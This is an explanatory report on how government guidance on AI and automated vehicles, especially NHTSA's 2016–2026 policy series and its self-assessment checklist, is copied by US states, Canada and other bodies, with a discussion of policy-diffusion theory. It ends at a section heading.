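# How One Agency's AI Guidance Becomes a Template for Other Domains

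## What agency guidance is and how it gets copied

Agency guidance is a document in which a government agency recommends conduct without creating a legal duty. Agencies publish guidance on many subjects, including drug trials and truck maintenance, and have relied on it heavily for artificial intelligence. The US road-safety regulator issued voluntary guidance for self-driving vehicles in 2016, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued a voluntary framework for managing AI risk in 2023. Other agencies, US states, companies and foreign governments have since reused parts of such documents, and some legislatures have put parts of them into law.

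A template is a text whose topics, vocabulary, procedure or legal device another body reuses. Political scientists call it diffusion when policymaking and its outcomes in one place influence those in another. The worry about templates is lock-in, where an early framing persists even where it fits badly because later texts and years of compliance work rest on it.

### Guidance and rules

In the United States, the line between guidance and a rule comes from the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. A rule binds the public. To make one, an agency normally publishes a proposal, takes comments, and publishes the final text at least 30 days before it takes effect. Anyone affected can then challenge the rule in court. An agency can issue guidance without the comment period or the 30-day wait. *Agency Use of Guidance Documents* (Congressional Research Service, 2021) divides guidance into interpretive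 rules, which explain how an agency reads a statute or regulation, and general statements of policy, which explain how the agency plans to use its discretion.

The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Administrative Rulemaking, Guidance, and Enforcement Procedures* (2026), in force since May 27, distinguishes guidance from binding law. If a guidance document recommends more than existing law requires, staff must include a prominent statement that it is not legally binding. Staff must also make a good-faith estimate of the document's cost, because the department accepts that firms spend money following guidance they are free to ignore. The department had repealed an earlier version of these procedures in 2021, so the rules about guidance also change with the administration.

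A disclaimer that guidance is non-binding does not settle whether a court will review it. The Congressional Research Service describes two Environmental Protection Agency documents that both carried such language. In one, the agency told its staff to recommend limits on mining projects in water permits. A federal appeals court declined to review it because state permitting authorities could ignore it and the agency could not base an enforcement action on it. The other covered air-pollution monitoring, and in practice it required state authorities to fix gaps in existing monitoring rules through the permits they issued. The court reviewed that one because companies needed the permits.

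### Why agencies choose it

Guidance appeals to agencies mainly because they can issue or withdraw it faster than a rule. It also takes less staff time, but the public is less involved. This trade-off is more attractive when the technology changes quickly. Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance* makes the usual argument that AI develops too quickly for the regulatory process, so governments turn to soft law, meaning programs that create substantial expectations the government cannot directly enforce. Soft law includes industry standards, certification schemes and codes of conduct as well as agency guidance. Some agencies also have no alternative. NIST cannot regulate AI companies, so the most it can offer them is a voluntary framework.

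*Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) observes that soft law for AI has appeared much faster and in greater volume than hard law. It gives the example of Canada, where the federal government seemed to settle on a voluntary code for generative AI, an impact assessment for automated decisions and a strategy for its own public service after the proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act stalled. The paper also identifies a risk of lock-in as rival standards and codes compete for users.

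A lot of soft law does very little. The Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* checked a worldwide collection of AI programs against more than 100 criteria and found that about two-thirds had no public mechanism for ensuring they were carried out. The programs that worked better had credible indirect enforcement, and people saw them as legitimate.

### How guidance gains force

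Agencies can enforce guidance indirectly, partly through their other powers. For *Federal Agency Guidance and the Power to Bind* (2019), Parrillo interviewed 135 people in government, industry and advocacy groups across eight regulatory fields and found that companies often do not treat guidance as optional. A company will follow it if it needs the agency's approval before it can act, expects to deal with the same officials for years, or fears an enforcement case. Many firms also employ people who argue internally for following guidance. The pressure is weaker where these conditions are weak, as with smaller workplaces under the federal workplace-safety agency. Parrillo attributes most of the pressure to the way Congress designed the regulatory schemes and finds little sign that officials are trying to coerce anyone indirectly.

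That explanation works for agencies that hold permits and penalties. A standards agency has neither, so its guidance needs help from outside.

Contracts are the simplest way to make guidance binding. A buyer can require a supplier to follow a named framework, and the supplier then has a duty to the buyer that it never had to the agency. But the parties can also agree on less protection than best practice as well as more, as *Large Language Models as a (Bad) Security Norm* (2025) points out for computer security. Public procurement works the same way, with a very large buyer. Insurers can make cover, or its price, depend on following a framework, though they have not settled whether to cover AI at all. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), some insurers have begun to move toward excluding AI-related harms from their policies, while others sell cover specific to AI.

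Negligence suits work more loosely. The court decides whether the defendant took reasonable care. A claimant can cite well-known guidance as evidence of what a careful company would have done, and a defendant who followed it can cite it as evidence of having taken reasonable care. The guidance does not decide the outcome in either case.

Legislatures can do the most to give guidance legal weight. Congress once told the Food and Drug Administration to ensure that its employees do not depart from the agency's guidance without justification and a supervisor's agreement, which constrains the agency but leaves companies formally free. It told the federal truck-safety agency to incorporate its guidance into regulations where practicable. A subtler method is the presumption of conformity, under which regulators assume that a company following a given code meets a legal duty. *Mapping General-Purpose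 AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) uses this presumption to decide which voluntary codes to include in its survey. It defines these codes as opt-in commitments from bodies with no governance function, and excludes them unless following the code creates a presumption of conformity with a duty already in force. An interim set of commitments that only anticipates future legislation therefore does not count.

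### What a copy can take

Suppose a city transport agency publishes guidance for delivery robots on sidewalks. It lists eight safety topics, defines a "safe stop", and recommends that each operator post a self-assessment every year. The city council then passes an ordinance that gives operators who follow the guidance an affirmative defense, which defeats liability if the defendant proves it.

A hospital authority with robots that carry medicines could take the list of topics, keeping the eight headings and writing its own text under each. A trade body for farm machinery could take the vocabulary and define a "safe stop" for harvesters. This is risky because a small robot that halts on a sidewalk is only in the way, while a harvester that halts in dry straw with a hot engine may start a fire, so the term would no longer mean the same thing. A school district could take the procedure and ask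 companies that sell tutoring software to post a yearly self-assessment on topics unrelated to robots. A state legislature could take the legal device and give a defense to employers whose hiring software follows a named framework, without adopting the eight topics or the safe stop.

The legal device has the most force but produces the least shared wording, so a text search will tend to miss the copies that matter most in court.

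### How policies spread

*Theorizing policy diffusion* (Blatter, Portmann and Rausis, 2021) summarizes and then criticizes the four mechanisms used in most diffusion research. Learning means that a government draws on the success or failure of a policy elsewhere. Competition means that a government adjusts its policy to attract mobile firms, capital or workers that its rivals also want. Coercion means that a stronger state or an international organization uses threats and promises to force a policy on a weaker government. Emulation means that a government adopts a policy because it looks like what a proper, modern government has.

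All four mechanisms can operate in the same policy area. In *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, Shipan and Volden (2008) studied three kinds of antismoking policy in the 675 largest US cities between 1975 and 2000. They found that cities learned from earlier adopters, competed economically with nearby cities, imitated larger ones and yielded to state governments.

The scheme is not settled. Gilardi (2016) finds a consensus on only three mechanisms and leaves coercion out. Blatter and colleagues object that emulation has become a residual category, and that researchers measure different mechanisms with the same indicators. Geographic proximity is the worst of these indicators, because two neighbors with the same policy may have learned from each other, competed or merely followed the same fashion.

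The Brussels effect, named by the legal scholar Anu Bradford in 2012, is a form of diffusion in which European Union rules spread through firms and legislatures elsewhere. A company that wants to sell in the EU must meet EU rules there, and if running separate versions of a product costs more than running one, it will apply the EU version everywhere. Legislatures outside Europe may then pass similar laws, sometimes at the urging of companies that already comply and want their domestic rivals to bear the same costs. The Brussels effect requires no treaty or threat, unlike the conditionality that Blatter and colleagues discuss, in which the EU makes membership or access to its common market depend on another state changing its policies.

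In *Learning from abroad*, Dolowitz and Marsh (2000) define policy transfer as the process in which knowledge about policies or institutions in one political setting feeds into their development in another. They distinguish four degrees, according to how much of the original survives. Copying adopts the policy directly and completely. Emulation adopts the ideas behind it but not the details. Combination mixes several sources. Inspiration means that a foreign policy prompted the change but left nothing recognizable in the result. In this literature, "emulation" can also mean a motive, and a government acting on that motive can copy a text word for word.

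Later researchers kept adding categories of policy transfer. Benson and Jordan (2011), in *What Have We Learned from Policy Transfer Research*, list photocopying, selective imitation and failed transfer among the additions, and remark that by then almost any movement of knowledge could count as transfer. They also review obstacles to transfer, including past decisions that limit the borrower's options and features of the original policy that depend on its home setting. For AI guidance, that setting includes the technology the guidance addressed.

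### What counts as evidence

Shared wording is the easiest evidence of copying to collect. *Agent-Enhanced Large Language Models for Researching Political Institutions* (2025) describes how researchers take model bills from an organization such as the American Legislative Exchange Council and run algorithms that detect reused text in a large body of state legislation. *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (2026) uses a similar method for school guidance, counting the exact phrases of five, eight and ten words that each pair of documents shares, as well as near-duplicate sentences. It gives passages from West Virginia, Utah and a template by TeachAI, an education initiative, as an example of copying. The counts don't show who copied from whom, though, and two states with the same sentence may both have taken it from a third source.

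Showing that one document borrowed from another, and doesn't just resemble it, requires evidence about the people involved. An acknowledgment in the later document is enough, as is a record that staff from one body gave technical assistance to the other, or testimony from the drafters about which documents they consulted.

Many governments have started public registers of the AI systems their agencies use, often under similar names, but similar names can hide differences in design. In *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers*, Das and Guha (2026) collected 8,368 records covering 72 countries and reduced the registers' designs to 23 comparable fields, such as the system's name, its legal basis and whether a person can appeal. For each pair of registers, they divided the number of fields that both had by the number that at least one had.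 The average across 120 pairs was 0.53, where 1 would mean identical designs.

If governments were copying whatever model was current, registers from about the same time should look more alike. Pairs that started within two years of each other were very slightly more alike, with an average similarity of 0.540, against 0.504 for pairs further apart. When Das and Guha randomly shuffled the starting years among the registers, a gap that large appeared about 18 percent of the time (p = 0.184), so they found no significant convergence. They also found no clear regional grouping. Chile and Colombia had the most similar registers, but the next closest match was between Mexico's register and a repository covering Europe.

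This is a modest test. It covers few registers and checks only whether a field is present, not how it is worded, so it could miss real copying. Still, shared fields don't prove copying, and different fields don't rule it out. Every register had the system's name and the responsible organization, which anyone would include even without a model to copy. A government could also borrow the idea of a register from a neighbor but choose its own fields.

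### Narrow systems and frontier AI

How well a borrowed template suits its new subject depends largely on the kind of AI it was written for. A narrow system does one task in a known setting, such as scoring loan applications or driving on mapped streets. Its makers can list the likely failures, testers can sample the conditions it will meet, and an identifiable organization deploys it. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, together with the agents that developers build on them. One such model may both write software and answer medical questions, and its developers discover some of its abilities only after training it. It can also pose risks before anyone buys it. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that some developers do not prioritize external deployment. Safeguards that begin at the point of sale would miss their models. The same paper reports growing concern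 that the risks go well beyond what insurers envisioned when they wrote most existing policies. A regulator who reuses a checklist for narrow systems may unintentionally assume that somebody can name the task and the setting in advance.

Any case of copying therefore raises five questions. Did the later body copy topics, vocabulary, procedure or a legal device? How did it come across them? How does the copy's legal force differ from the original's? What did the borrower leave out, deliberately or not? Which assumptions about the technology did it copy along with the text?

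## Federal automated-vehicle policy from 2013 to 2026

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US Department of Transportation agency that regulates vehicle safety, does not approve cars before they go on sale. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles against its safety standards, and the agency can order a recall if a vehicle turns out to have a dangerous defect. Many of the standards assume a human driver, but a company can add automated driving to a car with an ordinary steering wheel and pedals without violating them. NHTSA acknowledged in the *Federal Automated Vehicles Policy* (2016) that no specific federal legal barrier kept such a car off the market.

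Parrillo found that companies tend to follow guidance when they need an agency's permission to act. Developers who kept the steering wheel in their vehicles didn't need NHTSA's permission. Federal officials still wrote a series of guidance documents for them, and the documents changed with each administration's view of the technology.

| Date | Document | Main additions | Cut or left alone |
|---|---|---|---|
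| May 2013 | Preliminary statement | Five levels of automation, research plans, advice to states | – |
| January 2016 | Update to the statement | Promise of industry guidance and a model state policy | Caution gave way to encouragement |
| September 2016 | Federal Automated Vehicles Policy | 15 safety areas, assessment letter, model state policy | NHTSA's own levels |
| September 2017 | ADS 2.0 | 12 safety elements, public self-assessment | Three areas, the letter, Level 2 systems |
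| October 2018 | AV 3.0 | Other road transport, such as trucking and transit | Left the 12 elements in place |
| January 2020 | AV 4.0 | Principles for the whole federal government | Left the 12 elements in place |
| April 2025 | AV Framework | Three principles, wider exemptions, rewritten standards | Some crash-reporting duties |
| September 2026 | National Strategy | Four goals and a list of planned rules | Earlier policy statements, but no new safety elements yet |

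### From caution to encouragement

NHTSA's *Preliminary Statement of Policy Concerning Automated Vehicles*, dated May 30, 2013, opened with the prediction that motor vehicles might change more in the next ten to twenty years than in the previous hundred. The 14-page document set out five levels of automation, from 0 (none) to 4 (full self-driving), and a research program that included human factors (Roads & Bridges, *NHTSA unveils new policy, recommendations on self-driving vehicles*, 2013). According to Laurenza's *NHTSA's Drive For Automated Vehicle Safety*, the statement's main purpose was to caution the states. NHTSA strongly recommended that they keep self-driving vehicles off public roads except for testing.

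By January 2016, the agency now thought that widespread deployment of partially and fully automated vehicles was nearly feasible (NHTSA, 2016). It promised to propose best practices for industry and a model policy for states within six months. It also encouraged manufacturers to seek exemptions for test fleets, and warned that its existing legal authority was probably not enough.

### The 2016 policy

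The full policy arrived in September 2016, about two months late. NHTSA said it chose guidance over a rule to release an initial framework sooner. The policy had four parts: performance guidance for vehicles, a model policy for states, a description of the agency's current powers, and a discussion of new powers it might need.

The performance guidance covered 15 areas, from crash data to ethics. NHTSA replaced its own five levels with the SAE levels, a scale from 0 to 5 that the standards body SAE International uses to classify how driving is divided between the person and the system. The guidance applied in full to what are now called automated driving systems (ADS), the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task at Levels 3 to 5. Most of it also applied to Level 2, where the car steers and controls its speed but the driver has to keep watching the road. NHTSA asked makers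 of Level 2 systems to pay particular attention to the risk that drivers trust the car too much and stop watching.

Companies would report on the 15 areas in a safety assessment letter. For each area, a company official would tick a box to show that the system met the guidance, that it did not, or that the area did not apply, then sign and date the line. NHTSA expected the letter at least four months before a company began testing a new automated feature on public roads. It also wanted a new letter after any significant update, such as one that let a car drive faster or in a new area.

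The agency planned a rule to make the letter compulsory. Its next steps also included a possible rule requiring companies to register before using public roads and a possible safety standard for vehicles without a steering wheel or brake pedal. It planned to use its existing power to order companies to hand over data. Even the voluntary letter had to wait for clearance from the White House budget office, which the Paperwork Reduction Act requires before agencies collect information from the public.

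The policy was less consistent about the states. NHTSA wrote that it did not intend states to turn the performance guidance into legal requirements. Yet in the model state policy, it recommended that any company applying to test vehicles in a state declare that each vehicle followed the federal guidance and self-certify compliance. A state that adopted the model would have made voluntary federal guidance part of its permit process.

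### From 15 areas to 12 elements

A year later, under a new administration, NHTSA replaced the policy with *Automated Driving Systems 2.0* (ADS 2.0). The agency kept 12 of the 15 areas as "safety elements" and rewrote some of them.

| 2016 area | 2017 element | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| Data recording and sharing | Data recording | No more plans to share crash and near-miss data with other companies |
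| Privacy | None | An endnote and a web page |
| System safety | System safety | Little change |
| Vehicle cybersecurity | Vehicle cybersecurity | New advice on incident response plans |
| Human-machine interface | Human-machine interface | Little change |
| Crashworthiness | Crashworthiness | Protecting people in new seating layouts became something to "consider" |
| Consumer education and training | Consumer education and training | Little change |
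| Registration and certification | None | No explanation |
| Post-crash behavior | Post-crash ADS behavior | Focus moved from keeping damaged vehicles out of automated mode to making them safe right after a crash |
| Federal, state and local laws | Federal, state and local laws | Little change |
| Ethical considerations | None | An endnote and a web page |
| Operational design domain | Operational design domain | No more request for a plain-language summary in the owner's manual |
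| Object and event detection and response | Object and event detection and response | A citation replaced a list of 28 example driving skills |
| Fallback (minimal risk condition) | Fallback (minimal risk condition) | Little change |
| Validation methods | Validation methods | Test programs "may", no longer "should", combine simulation, track and road |

The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which an automated vehicle is designed to work, such as certain roads, speeds and weather. A minimal risk condition is the state the vehicle falls back to when something goes wrong, such as being stopped on the shoulder.

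Two of the three dropped areas, privacy and ethics, had been among the most unusual for a car regulator. Under privacy, the 2016 policy had asked companies to collect as little personal data as they needed and to give owners a choice about the use of location and driver-behavior data. Under ethics, NHTSA had pointed out that a car's programming may determine whose safety comes first when the car cannot protect everyone, even if nobody meant to write such a rule. It wanted companies to develop these rules openly, with input from regulators, drivers, passengers and vulnerable road users. Under the third area, registration and certification, companies were to send NHTSA a description of their automated systems and provide information inside the car about what the system could do.

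NHTSA gave thin reasons for the change. An endnote acknowledges that privacy and ethics "are also important elements for entities to deliberate" and refers readers to a website. For the 12 elements that stayed, the agency cited research by the Transportation Research Board, universities and its own staff, and said it believed they represented an industry consensus on the most salient design issues. An Insurance Journal summary said the change "revises unnecessary design elements", which is hard to reconcile with the endnote. Nobody gave a reason for removing registration. The broader motive is clearer in the opening messages, where the department promised to encourage new entrants and NHTSA promised not to impede progress with unnecessary barriers.

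Besides cutting headings, the 2017 guidance mostly "encouraged" companies to act where the 2016 text had used "should." It also covered only Levels 3 to 5, so it no longer addressed drivers who relied too heavily on Level 2 systems.

NHTSA also replaced the letter with a voluntary safety self-assessment (VSSA), a public document in which a developer says how it addresses the safety elements. The agency dropped the four-month wait, the signatures and the "does not meet" box, so a company could now say either that it had considered an element or that the element did not apply. NHTSA said it could not compel anyone to publish a VSSA and would not approve the ones it saw.

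NHTSA turned its model policy for states into looser "best practices". It removed the certification that test vehicles followed the federal guidance and left states the option of asking for a company's safety plan. It also strongly encouraged states not to write the guidance into their statutes. Some state officials did not take that advice, and Canadian officials borrowed from the text too.

### Nine years without a replacement

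In 2016 the department promised to revise the guidance within a year and roughly annually after that. ADS 2.0 met the first deadline, and in it NHTSA again planned to update the guidance regularly as the technology and evidence developed.

None of the documents that followed revised the 12 elements. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Preparing for the Future of Transportation*, known as AV 3.0, came out in October 2018 and built on ADS 2.0 without replacing it. It offered guidance to a range of industry sectors, according to METRO Magazine's *U.S. DOT releases multimodal guidance for on-road automated vehicles* (2018). In January 2020, the department and the White House jointly published AV 4.0, which set out principles for the whole federal government. A year later, the department based a plan on those principles, with goals such as collaboration, transparency and a more modern regulatory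 environment. Connected Automated Driving's *Automated Vehicles Comprehensive Plan* (2021) summarizes the plan.

In April 2025, the second Trump administration announced a new framework with three principles: keep existing operations safe, remove unnecessary regulatory barriers, and enable commercial deployment. The National Strategy of September 3, 2026 extended this framework to the whole Department of Transportation, with four goals: safety, regulatory certainty, American innovation, and highway corridors where states can exchange data. Fischer (2026), in *The Road Ahead for Driverless Vehicles*, notes that the strategy supersedes the department's policy statements back to 2016 but creates no new binding obligations. The trade paper TheTrucker.com complained in *US DOT says automated vehicles will be built* that the announcement set goals without outlining how to reach them.

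The strategy superseded the old policy series, but in September 2026 NHTSA was still preparing the voluntary guidance that would succeed ADS 2.0. Fischer expects the new guidance to cover remote operation, over-the-air software updates, emergency responders and safety management systems, which are company-wide processes for finding and controlling risks. NHTSA has addressed software updates before. In 2016 it wanted a new letter whenever an update significantly changed a system, but in 2017 it said only that companies would "presumably wish to update" their self-assessments.

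The 12 elements have survived partly because of lock-in. In 2025 NHTSA was still seeking permission to collect VSSAs based on the 2017 list. But nothing in ADS 2.0 stopped the agency from writing a better one. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy* blames years of "policy inaction" under the Biden administration, which is only part of the explanation. The first Trump administration also published two policy documents after ADS 2.0 without changing the elements, and under Biden NHTSA was concentrating on compulsory reporting.

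### What became of the self-assessments

Twelve companies had published a VSSA by February 2019, when NHTSA praised them in a press release, and 16 had done so by June. In August 2026, the agency's index, *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment*, listed 26 companies. The index also has a section for links that the agency removed because they were inactive. Three of the 12 companies from early 2019 (Bosch, Starsky Robotics and Uber) are missing from the main list.

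The total of 26 overstates the number of active developers who take part, because the list includes Ike, a trucking start-up that Nuro bought in 2020, and Apple, which ended its car project in 2024. Tesla is absent, although it launched a robotaxi service in Austin in 2025. The count also does not measure quality, and NHTSA states that inclusion is not an endorsement. The field is still fairly small. The Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2026) describes vehicles that need little or nothing from a driver as mostly limited to particular services in certain cities.

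The agency has always justified the VSSA by its effect on public trust. Heidi King, then NHTSA's deputy administrator, argued in the 2019 release that open communication was essential to public acceptance of the technology. In its 2025 case for continuing the program, NHTSA said a VSSA should show the public, particularly states and consumers, that companies consider safety, work with the department, set their own industry norms, and build confidence through transparency. Companies can do this without giving away intellectual property.

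In 2017, Consumer Watchdog, a California advocacy group, called ADS 2.0 a road map that let manufacturers do whatever they wanted and turned public roads into private laboratories. That was harsh, since NHTSA kept its power to investigate defects and order recalls, but the format of the VSSA supports a milder version of the complaint. NHTSA asked for concise information and wrote that a VSSA should not be an exhaustive account of what a company did. The form gives companies no way to report a shortfall, and nobody checks the answers. A state official who reads one learns what a developer chose to publicize, which has some value but gives little basis for deciding whether the vehicle is safe.

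### From requests to orders

In June 2021, NHTSA turned to a stronger tool, the "special and general order authority" it had planned in 2016 to use for gathering data. It issued Standing General Order 2021-01, which requires named companies to report crashes involving an ADS or certain Level 2 driver-assistance systems. Before the order, according to NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026), the agency learned of such crashes haphazardly, from news reports, referrals by police and other local bodies, or companies that chose to contact it.

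NHTSA amended the order later in 2021, in 2023 and in April 2025. The 2025 amendment ended required reporting for some types of crash that seldom led to follow-up. It also ended the requirements that multiple companies report the same crash and that companies with no crashes file a monthly report saying so. From June to the end of 2025, NHTSA received reports of 517 alleged crashes involving an ADS and 787 involving Level 2 systems. Its contacts with companies between June 2025 and July 2026 contributed to seven formal investigations and prompted seven recalls. The agency is now writing a proposal to turn the order into a regulation.

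A large share of the crashes that NHTSA now tracks involve Level 2 systems, which it dropped from its main safety guidance in 2017. The crash reports make that decision look worse. The two totals don't show that Level 2 is more dangerous, because far more cars have Level 2 features and the order does not treat the two groups identically.

AV STEP, proposed in January 2025, fell between guidance and regulation. Participation would have been voluntary, but participating companies would have had to provide independent assessments and regular reports in return for federal review and a route to exemptions. The proposal has not become a rule, and NHTSA left it out of its July 2026 summary of its automated-vehicle work.

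NHTSA's guidance now has the most force when companies apply for exemptions. A company that wants to sell a vehicle without a steering wheel or pedals usually has to ask for an exemption from the existing standards, and in 2026 NHTSA granted the first one for purpose-built commercial robotaxis, as Fischer reports. The agency can attach binding conditions, which under its new approach it will put in an "operational authorization" that it can revise as the system improves or problems appear. In July 2026 it published interim guidance on what information applicants should provide. Applicants are in the situation Parrillo described, which did not arise under the policies of 2016 and 2017.

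That leverage may not last. NHTSA has proposed changes to several standards so that vehicles without manual controls would no longer need, for example, a gear display or windshield wipers. NHTSA expects that it may no longer need to exempt individual vehicles once it finishes this work. In March 2026 it began work on performance requirements for the driving system itself, which it expects to issue as one or more binding safety standards. These must be objective, so that a manufacturer can test its own vehicle and know whether it passes. Lockridge (2026), in *What DOT's Automated Vehicle Strategy Means for Trucking*, points out that the agency was only preparing an advance notice, the stage before a proposed rule, and that specific requirements were a long way from final. If NHTSA removes the old barriers well before the new standards take effect, it will lose its means of reviewing these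 vehicles before they are on the road.

International rules may help fill the gap. On June 24, 2026, the United States voted for a UN global technical regulation on automated driving that requires manufacturers to have a safety management system and submit a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. The regulation is not binding in the United States until NHTSA adopts its own rule. In a letter quoted by the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), Secretary Duffy also called for mandatory safety management systems and national data sharing, along with a voluntary pilot program that would override state laws.

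### The 94 percent figure

Federal officials justified much of this policy by blaming most crashes on human error, but within a year they had applied that claim to three different sets of crashes. In the 2016 document, NHTSA wrote that 94 percent of crashes "can be tied to a human choice or error". In the opening message of ADS 2.0, Secretary Elaine Chao went further, writing that human error was the major factor in 94 percent of all fatal crashes. The executive summary on the next page attributed nine out of ten serious crashes to human behavior.

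The figure comes from a NHTSA survey of 5,470 crashes between 2005 and 2007. Investigators assigned each crash a "critical reason", the last failure in the chain of events before it, and attributed that reason to the driver in 94 percent of cases. When NHTSA published the figure in 2015, it warned that a critical reason is neither the cause of a crash nor a finding of fault. If a driver braked late on a wet road with worn markings and a badly placed sign, the survey would probably record a driver error, although a better road might have prevented the crash. The survey covered crashes in which a car or other light vehicle needed towing, rather than fatal crashes specifically, so the 2017 wording was wrong about both the cause and the kind of crash.

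The number was also a poor guide to what automation could achieve. In 2020 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, analyzed crashes from the same survey and estimated that automated vehicles would prevent about a third of them if they avoided only perception errors and driver incapacity, such as drunkenness or sleep. Many of the rest involved choices such as driving too fast for the conditions. Whether an automated vehicle avoids those choices depends on how its developers weigh safety against speed and passengers' preferences, which is close to the ethical question that NHTSA had removed from its list.

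In 2022 Jennifer Homendy, chair of the National Transportation Safety Board, an independent agency that investigates accidents, publicly criticized the U.S. Department of Transportation for continuing to use the figure. NHTSA did not use it in its July 2026 case for automated vehicles. The department's *National Roadway Safety Strategy* (2026) instead calls for a road system that anticipates human mistakes and has several layers of protection against them. But ADS 2.0 still has the claim about fatal crashes in its opening message, where people who borrow from the document will see it.

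## Automated-vehicle guidance in state rules and in Canada

States began passing laws on self-driving cars before NHTSA had any guidance for them. Nevada passed a law in 2011 and California in 2012. The Eno Center for Transportation's *California Prepares Driverless Testing Regulations for the Next Wave of AVs* (2017) reports that these two laws largely inspired those of the next 19 states and Washington, D.C., and that a handful of states copied California's nearly word for word. The Eno Center, a policy institute, doesn't name those states, so its claim is weaker evidence than a comparison of the texts would be.

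The Eno Center also says that the early laws assumed a human behind the wheel. California's was a partial exception, because it told the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to write rules for vehicles with or without a person inside. The DMV's first testing rules, from 2014, still required a driver who could take over immediately. When the DMV turned to cars with nobody in them, it too started borrowing from another agency's guidance.

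### The federal letter in California's drafts

NHTSA published its Federal Automated Vehicles Policy on September 20, 2016, and the California DMV had a draft based partly on it ten days later. The DMV's *Express Terms* (2016) required a manufacturer to certify that it would test in accordance with the federal performance guidance and to include in its permit application a copy of its safety assessment letter to NHTSA. The definition of the operational design domain also closely followed the federal glossary.

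The federal policy had given states mixed signals about such requirements, and the Eno Center describes significant confusion over what states were supposed to do.

The formal proposal of March 2017 dropped the certification from the conditions for an ordinary testing permit and required the letter only for driverless testing and for deployment, meaning use by the public. In its *Initial Statement of Reasons*, the California DMV defended the requirement by arguing that federal rules and guidelines gave the state a basis for meeting its own safety obligations under the 2012 law, and that a company's participation in the federal process was evidence that it had designed and tested its vehicles robustly and was cooperating with NHTSA.

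The DMV had few other sources of evidence. It had considered requiring each company to pass a third-party driving test, but dropped the idea because it could not write pass/fail criteria that every tester would apply the same way. Asking for a copy of a federal letter was much easier, although the DMV acknowledged that NHTSA was still setting up the process for submitting one.

Two free-market think tanks criticized the requirement. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *California's Proposed Autonomous Vehicle Rules Could Be Improved* quoted NHTSA's statement that the guidance was "not intended for States to codify as legal requirements". It added that NHTSA had no template for the letter and no process for reviewing it, and that the new administration might change the policy dramatically. R Street's *California DMV takes a 'self-driving' news dump* argued that neither state nor federal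 law should force automakers to comply with standards that had not gone through notice and comment. R Street wanted NHTSA to stress that the policy was voluntary before other states made the same mistake.

The notice-and-comment argument was strong against the 2016 draft, which would have made companies certify that they followed the guidance, but weaker against the 2017 text, which required only a copy of the letter. A company could have marked "does not meet" for all 15 areas and still supplied the required document. The DMV had also opened its own proposal to public comment for 45 days. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's practical objection was stronger, because a state that requires a copy of a federal form depends on the federal government to keep the form in use.

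NHTSA abolished the letter that September. On October 10, 2017, the California DMV deleted the requirement and instead asked any manufacturer that had already published a safety assessment to send it a copy. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* says the change was necessary to conform to NHTSA's direction. Although California, unlike NHTSA, could refuse a permit, it let a nonbinding federal document set the limit of its own rule.

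California's October revision included some ideas from 2016 that NHTSA had since dropped. It required a company to file a revised application before it moved a driverless test car to a new type of road or a new area, or raised its maximum speed by more than 15 miles per hour. NHTSA had asked for a new letter after similar changes but later dropped the request. The revision also kept a requirement to disclose what personal information a car might collect about its passengers, although NHTSA had removed privacy from its list a month earlier. The DMV does not credit NHTSA for either requirement and may have developed both independently.

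The rules were final by early 2018. CalChamber, the state's chamber of commerce, noted in *State OKs Driverless Testing, Public Use Rules for Autonomous Vehicles* (2018) that they left out trucks. It also pointed to other states that were encouraging the technology without prescriptive rules.

### Attempts to make the checklist compulsory

The House of Representatives tried to settle the matter for the whole country on September 6, 2017, when it passed the SELF DRIVE Act (H.R. 3388) without opposition. The bill gave the Department of Transportation two years to issue a rule requiring every developer to submit a "safety assessment certification" explaining how it was addressing safety. Until then, developers would have had to send NHTSA the letters described in the 2016 policy or its successor.

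The bill would have barred the department from making companies wait for a review before testing or deployment, so it would not have created a permit system. It would also have stopped states from regulating the design, construction or performance of automated vehicles. Six days after the vote, NHTSA published ADS 2.0, which dropped the letter that the bill's interim duty relied on. The full Senate never voted on its own version, and neither bill became law.

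Pennsylvania also called for a mandatory version of the federal checklist, which it needed more than California did. Companies were testing in Pittsburgh, but until the legislature acted in 2022, the state's transportation department had no general power to license them and relied on its own voluntary testing guidance. A federal requirement would have given Pennsylvania information that it could not demand itself.

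### Canada's Safety Assessment

Transport Canada, the federal transport department, published its *Safety Assessment for Automated Driving Systems in Canada* in 2019 and described it as closely aligned with US guidance. Like ADS 2.0, it is voluntary and covers Levels 3 to 5. Staying close to the US text made practical sense because manufacturers sell many of the same models in both countries and certify their own vehicles in each, so a company could reuse much of one assessment in the other.

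Seven of the 12 US elements have an obvious counterpart in the Canadian document: the operational design domain, object and event detection, validation, the human-machine interface, cybersecurity, consumer education and crash protection. Canada widened some of them. Its section on the human-machine interface, for example, also covers whether people with disabilities can use the controls. The other five US elements (system safety, fallback, post-crash behavior, data recording and compliance with traffic law) match less closely because the Canadian document covers much of this material under broader headings, such as safety systems and cooperation with government and the police.

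Canada's guidance also has headings for user privacy and software updates, which are not among the elements in ADS 2.0. A Canadian company that reused its American assessment would therefore have had to add material on both.

Some of the borrowing happened through the officials who license drivers and register vehicles. The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators has members in the United States and Canada, and NHTSA had worked with it on the 2016 model state policy. In 2018 the association published guidelines for states and provinces on testing and deploying automated vehicles. The Canadian Council of Motor Transport Administrators, which brings together provincial, territorial and federal officials, published a Canadian edition that year that built on the American one. Because the same network of officials worked on both texts, this is better evidence that the guidance spread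 than similar headings alone.

### California's safety case

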